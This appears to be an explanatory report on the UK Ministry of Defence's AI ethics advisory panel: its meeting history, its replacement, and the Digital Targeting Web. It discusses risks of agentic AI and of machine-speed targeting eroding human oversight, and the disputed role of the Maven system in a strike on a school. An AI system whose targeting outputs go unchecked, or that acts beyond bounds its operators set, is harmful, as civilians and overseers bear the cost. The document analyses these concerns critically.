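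Even if the MoD applied that rule strictly, many campaigners would still object. The MoD declined to list forbidden systems because it judges an AI system by how it does something, not by what it does. It thinks its teams could probably deliver most concepts ethically with the right controls. Article 36 wants to ban weapons that target people, however well those weapons work. Under the MoD's approach, the principles might delay such a weapon while engineers improved its controls, but would be unlikely to rule it out.

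## How often did the Ministry of Defence consult the panel, and what replaced it?

The panel met eleven times between March 2021 and December 2025, at very uneven intervals. Drone Wars UK named only three of the chairs in its account of the first five meetings. Paul Wyatt, director general for security policy, may have chaired the May 2024 meeting, because he is the first official listed after the external members in the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024).

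| Date | Chair | Time since last meeting | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2021 | Sir Stephen Lovegrove, permanent secretary | – | Draft ethical principles |
| 26 March 2021 | – | 25 days | Revised principles and examples of their use |
| 7 October 2021 | Laurence Lee, second permanent secretary | 6 months | Putting the principles into practice |
| 5 July 2022 | – | 9 months | The new AI strategy and the panel's future role |
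| 19 April 2023 | Damian Parminter, director general for strategy | 9½ months | Draft paper on implementation |
| 15 September 2023 | Paul Lincoln, second permanent secretary | 5 months | Transparency and three AI projects |
| 25 January 2024 | Paul Lincoln | 4 months | The Lords report and drones for medics |
| 24 May 2024 | Possibly Paul Wyatt | 4 months | Applying the new directive, urgent purchases |
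| 27 September 2024 | Paul Lincoln | 4 months | Chair's update, including publication of minutes |
| 19 February 2025 | Paul Lincoln | 5 months | AI agents |
| 3 December 2025 | Tim Dafforn, chief scientific adviser (stand-in) | 9½ months | Revising AI policy, AI in targeting |

### Was senior commitment waning?

In August 2023 Drone Wars UK argued that the MoD's commitment to ethical AI was "slowly waning". It thought top officials were losing interest and leaving their subordinates to chair the panel while meeting dates slipped. The record up to then fitted this fairly well. The permanent secretary had chaired the first meeting, the second permanent secretary the third and a director general the fifth. At the first meeting officials had talked of meeting quarterly, but the last two gaps between meetings had each lasted about nine months.

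Some of this has a more innocent explanation. The Ministry of Defence's terms of reference allowed quarterly meetings at most, so the MoD had not promised four a year. The second permanent secretary was also the official responsible for AI policy, so the first change of chair looks like a sensible division of labour. The MoD probably delayed the July 2022 meeting until it had released the Defence AI Strategy, which it had meant to publish the previous October but released only in June.

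That last explanation does little to defend the MoD, because it means the department finished its strategy and its policy on autonomous weapons during eight months in which the panel did not meet. Members could comment on drafts by email, but they could not question officials together or hear each other's objections.

Drone Wars UK conceded that delays might be normal for new initiatives in large organisations, but asked whether the MoD would allow them on a critical equipment project. Apparently it would, since POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, reported in May 2026 that the MoD was behind schedule with its Digital Backbone, the programme meant to let the armed forces share data. Late meetings are therefore weak evidence that the MoD cared less about ethics than about equipment.

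But Lincoln chaired the next meeting, in September 2023, and at least three of the following four, and the gaps between meetings shrank to between four and five months. The improvement began a few weeks after Drone Wars UK published its criticism, while the Lords committee was taking evidence, so outside pressure may have contributed. The claim that commitment was waning proved wrong for about the next eighteen months.

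The February 2025 meeting shows what the panel could do when it met regularly. The subject was agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal with some independence instead of just answering a question. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, explained how language models were turning into agents that act in the world, and a Dstl scientist outlined possible military uses, such as logistics and command and control. Colosimo warned that unbounded agency would create unbounded risk, and described engineering methods for limiting it, such as independent safeguards and bounds that the operator sets.

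According to the Ministry of Defence's minutes, the discussion raised some practical difficulties: systems with more agents can fail in more ways, operators need training in how to disagree with an agent, and existing benchmarks were not yet good enough for comparing human and AI performance. The MoD also needed its own tests for people and machines working together. Some of the officers responsible for ethical AI in their parts of the MoD observed the session and could use what they heard in their work.

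At the end of the meeting, a policy adviser said that officials intended to bring an analysis of the MoD's "Responsible AI Assurance Statements" to the next one. Members would presumably have learned something from it about how the department was applying its own rules. But the next meeting took place more than nine months later, and its minutes do not mention the analysis.

### The December 2025 meeting

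The claim of waning commitment looks much stronger from this point on. Dafforn, the chief scientific adviser, chaired the December meeting because the director general for transformation, who was already a rank below Lincoln, could not. Moore-Bick told members that the MoD was still deciding who would chair the panel in future, as part of a reorganisation called Defence Reform.

Attendance had also fallen. In February, eight external members met Lincoln, an air vice-marshal and several senior digital and technology officials. In December, six external members met Dafforn, Moore-Bick, two policy advisers, a private secretary and a military assistant. A reorganisation explains some of this, and external members can miss meetings for their own reasons. Still, the MoD could have found a chair in nine months if it had regarded the panel as important.

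The panel had plenty to do. Moore-Bick said the MoD needed to refresh its approach to AI because so much had changed since 2022, including the arrival of ChatGPT. He asked members where policy on responsible AI needed more work. They suggested covering AI agents, cyber security and the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence. They also suggested defining AI clearly enough to discourage "AI washing", where a supplier passes off ordinary software as AI.

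The advice was not hostile to military AI, and much of the meeting would have encouraged an official who wanted to adopt it quickly. The Ministry of Defence's minutes record a suggestion that the new policy should focus on "the ethical risks of not using AI", while keeping in mind problems such as people's tendency to trust machines too readily.

Members called the Strategic Defence Review, the government's 2025 plan for the armed forces, a "missed opportunity" because it included too little about the MoD's responsibility for shaping the norms and laws on military AI. They thought the department could be more ambitious. They also doubted that an organisation as large as the MoD could innovate as quickly as Ukraine, though they hoped the reorganisation would help.

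Members then asked to meet more often, saying the MoD could do more to make time for the panel if it wanted to engage credibly with these questions. The MoD had told them earlier in the session that the panel remained "highly relevant". Dafforn replied that officials would draw up a plan for regular meetings, but the panel did not meet again.

### The AI Expert Advisory Group

In autumn 2026 Drone Wars UK reported that the MoD had replaced the panel with a new AI Expert Advisory Group, and remarked, "Experts apparently being preferred to ethics." The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit news organisation, reported on 13 November 2026 that the new group had not yet met. By then more than eleven months had passed since the December meeting, the longest gap without a meeting since the MoD set up the panel.

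In August 2026, the Ministry of Defence's web page still described a working panel that met "several times a year", chaired by the second permanent secretary. The panel had met once in the previous twelve months, under a different chair. The MoD may have changed its arrangements for outside ethical advice after August, or it may not have updated the page, but either way the page gave the public a misleading account of those arrangements that summer.

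The MoD does not appear to have published the new group's remit, its membership or its reasons for the change. Covering ethics alongside technical and commercial questions might be an improvement, because ethical advice would reach the people dealing with design and purchasing. The risk is that ethics becomes one item on a long agenda and that the MoD fills the seats with engineers and executives. Leaving out Moyes would by itself remove the campaigners' perspective.

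The new title alone is weak evidence. The MoD named its file of the old panel's terms of reference "AI Ethics Expert Advisory Panel", so it once saw no conflict between ethics and expertise. But the MoD chose to drop "ethics", and the Drone Wars UK post sets that choice beside ministers' decision to give the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce £100 million and "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". The exemptions may only concern purchasing, and the quoted phrase does not mention ethical controls. Even so, the MoD had relaxed some of its internal checks on AI during a year in which its outside ethics advisers did not meet.

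### The Digital Targeting Web

Critics worry most about the Digital Targeting Web, which the MoD announced in May 2025, three months after the panel's tenth meeting. It will link the sensors, headquarters and weapons of all the armed services. Luke Pollard, then a defence minister, described it as an "ecosystem" for moving targeting data between networks, rather than a single piece of equipment or software, in a written answer included in Parallel Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2025).

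In POST's hypothetical example, a ground radar detects what may be an enemy tank, and the network alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the system then matches the target to the best weapon nearby, which might be artillery, an armed drone or another tank. POST describes the web as decision support for human operators. General Sir Richard Barrons, who co-wrote the Strategic Defence Review, told MPs in July 2026 that it would rank targets and allocate them to weapons, with AI managing the data, "supervised by clever people".

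The government promised a basic version in 2026 and the full web in 2027. It initially put £1 billion into the project. According to Drone Wars UK, the Defence Investment Plan of summer 2026 gave the project £1.8 billion, in addition to more than £5 billion for military AI systems.

The panel's only chance to discuss this was in December 2025. Blanchard spoke that day about AI that supports targeting decisions, as the Digital Targeting Web will, but the Ministry of Defence's minutes do not mention the project, which is its biggest targeting programme. Members would have needed another meeting to learn how the MoD would apply Blanchard's advice to it.

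The MoD's brief to industry, the *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), shows why they might have wanted one. It tells companies to "assume automation; prove trust" and to design for operations at machine speed. Software must identify possible targets automatically and present them to users. None of the brief's nine guiding principles mentions ethics, but they call for explainable systems and for audit trails that nobody can alter. These would go some way towards tracking AI-informed decisions, as someone proposed at the December meeting.

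The brief also requires AI support to operate within the legal framework for targeting, and has human operators check the AI's outputs against the rules of engagement. But it says humans "need to remain in the loop, augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions", which, taken literally, leaves the decisions to the machine. The MoD almost certainly meant that the AI should do the augmenting, since the brief's example has humans validating what the AI recommends. The wording is still remarkable in a document that tells companies what to build, and an outside ethicist would probably have caught it.

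### "Accelerate tempo, not constrain it"

According to the UK Defence Journal, the core team's strategic principles for the project include the statement that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it." *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, by Robert Tollast, Noah Sylvia and Matthew Savill, argues that this principle reflects a misunderstanding of what safeguards are for. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, published the paper in August 2026. Legal reviews and technical checks are extra steps, so they take time even when software does part of the work. The paper compares them to friction, which cannot make a moving object go faster.

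One version of the project team's principle is reasonable, because lawyers and planners can do a lot of checking before a war starts, and a commander who already knows the limits can decide faster than one who has to ask. The industry brief calls for "policy-as-code", which means writing rules into software that applies them automatically. Panel members had themselves said in December that clear ethical boundaries could allow "faster progress".

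But a boundary sometimes has to stop an attack. The members thought ethics could help the MoD move faster, whereas the project's principle makes speed a requirement that ethics must meet. If a legal check keeps delaying strikes because the intelligence is poor, an engineer following the principle would conclude that the check needs fixing. Automating the checks also raises the worry about human judgement that came up in December.

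The strike on the school in Minab shows what can go wrong when planners have to check targets at the pace of an attack. According to Bloomberg's investigation, which Drone Wars UK quotes, US planners had to reassess more than a thousand potential targets in days, when similar work had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. The school had once been part of a naval facility, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years. Some staff expected Maven, the American AI targeting system, to flag out-of-date information. Three months before the strike, Blanchard had warned the panel about people acting on false outputs.

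How far AI was to blame for the strike is disputed. The RUSI paper cites the attribution of the strike to human error, and defenders of Maven point out that people supplied its data. That defence offers limited reassurance, because the people involved were relying on the software to catch their mistakes. Drone Wars UK says that if planners hit 1,000 targets a day, even a 1% failure rate could mean ten incidents of civilian harm daily. The 1% is illustrative, but it shows why the group objects to faster targeting even if accuracy stays the same. The group's director, Chris Cole, told Computer Weekly that speeding up these decisions "significantly erodes human oversight and accountability".

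RUSI is a more awkward critic for the MoD than Drone Wars UK because it wants British targeting to work better and faster. Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, all technology or defence companies, supported its project, though RUSI says its research is independent. According to the UK Defence Journal, RUSI's paper argues that in a large war ministers will have to let mid-level and even junior commanders authorise most strikes, and accept the political consequences when some kill civilians. Drone Wars UK would probably disagree, and the two organisations share only the view that safeguards must be able to slow things down.

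Some practitioners RUSI interviewed doubted even the need for rigorous legal and ethical safeguards, since Britain's enemies do not feel bound by them. Moyes had disputed a similar assumption at the panel's first meeting. RUSI also noted that the MoD had recently pointed out weaknesses in its own policies for limiting civilian harm.

The law of armed conflict still applies to the Digital Targeting Web without the panel, and so should the MoD's directive on dependable AI. But since December 2025 the MoD has had no regular meeting at which outsiders can ask how officials are applying those rules to a particular programme. The public has little chance of finding out directly. When Drone Wars UK compiled a list of 26 British military AI programmes in 2026, the MoD refused to give it any details of three RAF projects, Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon.
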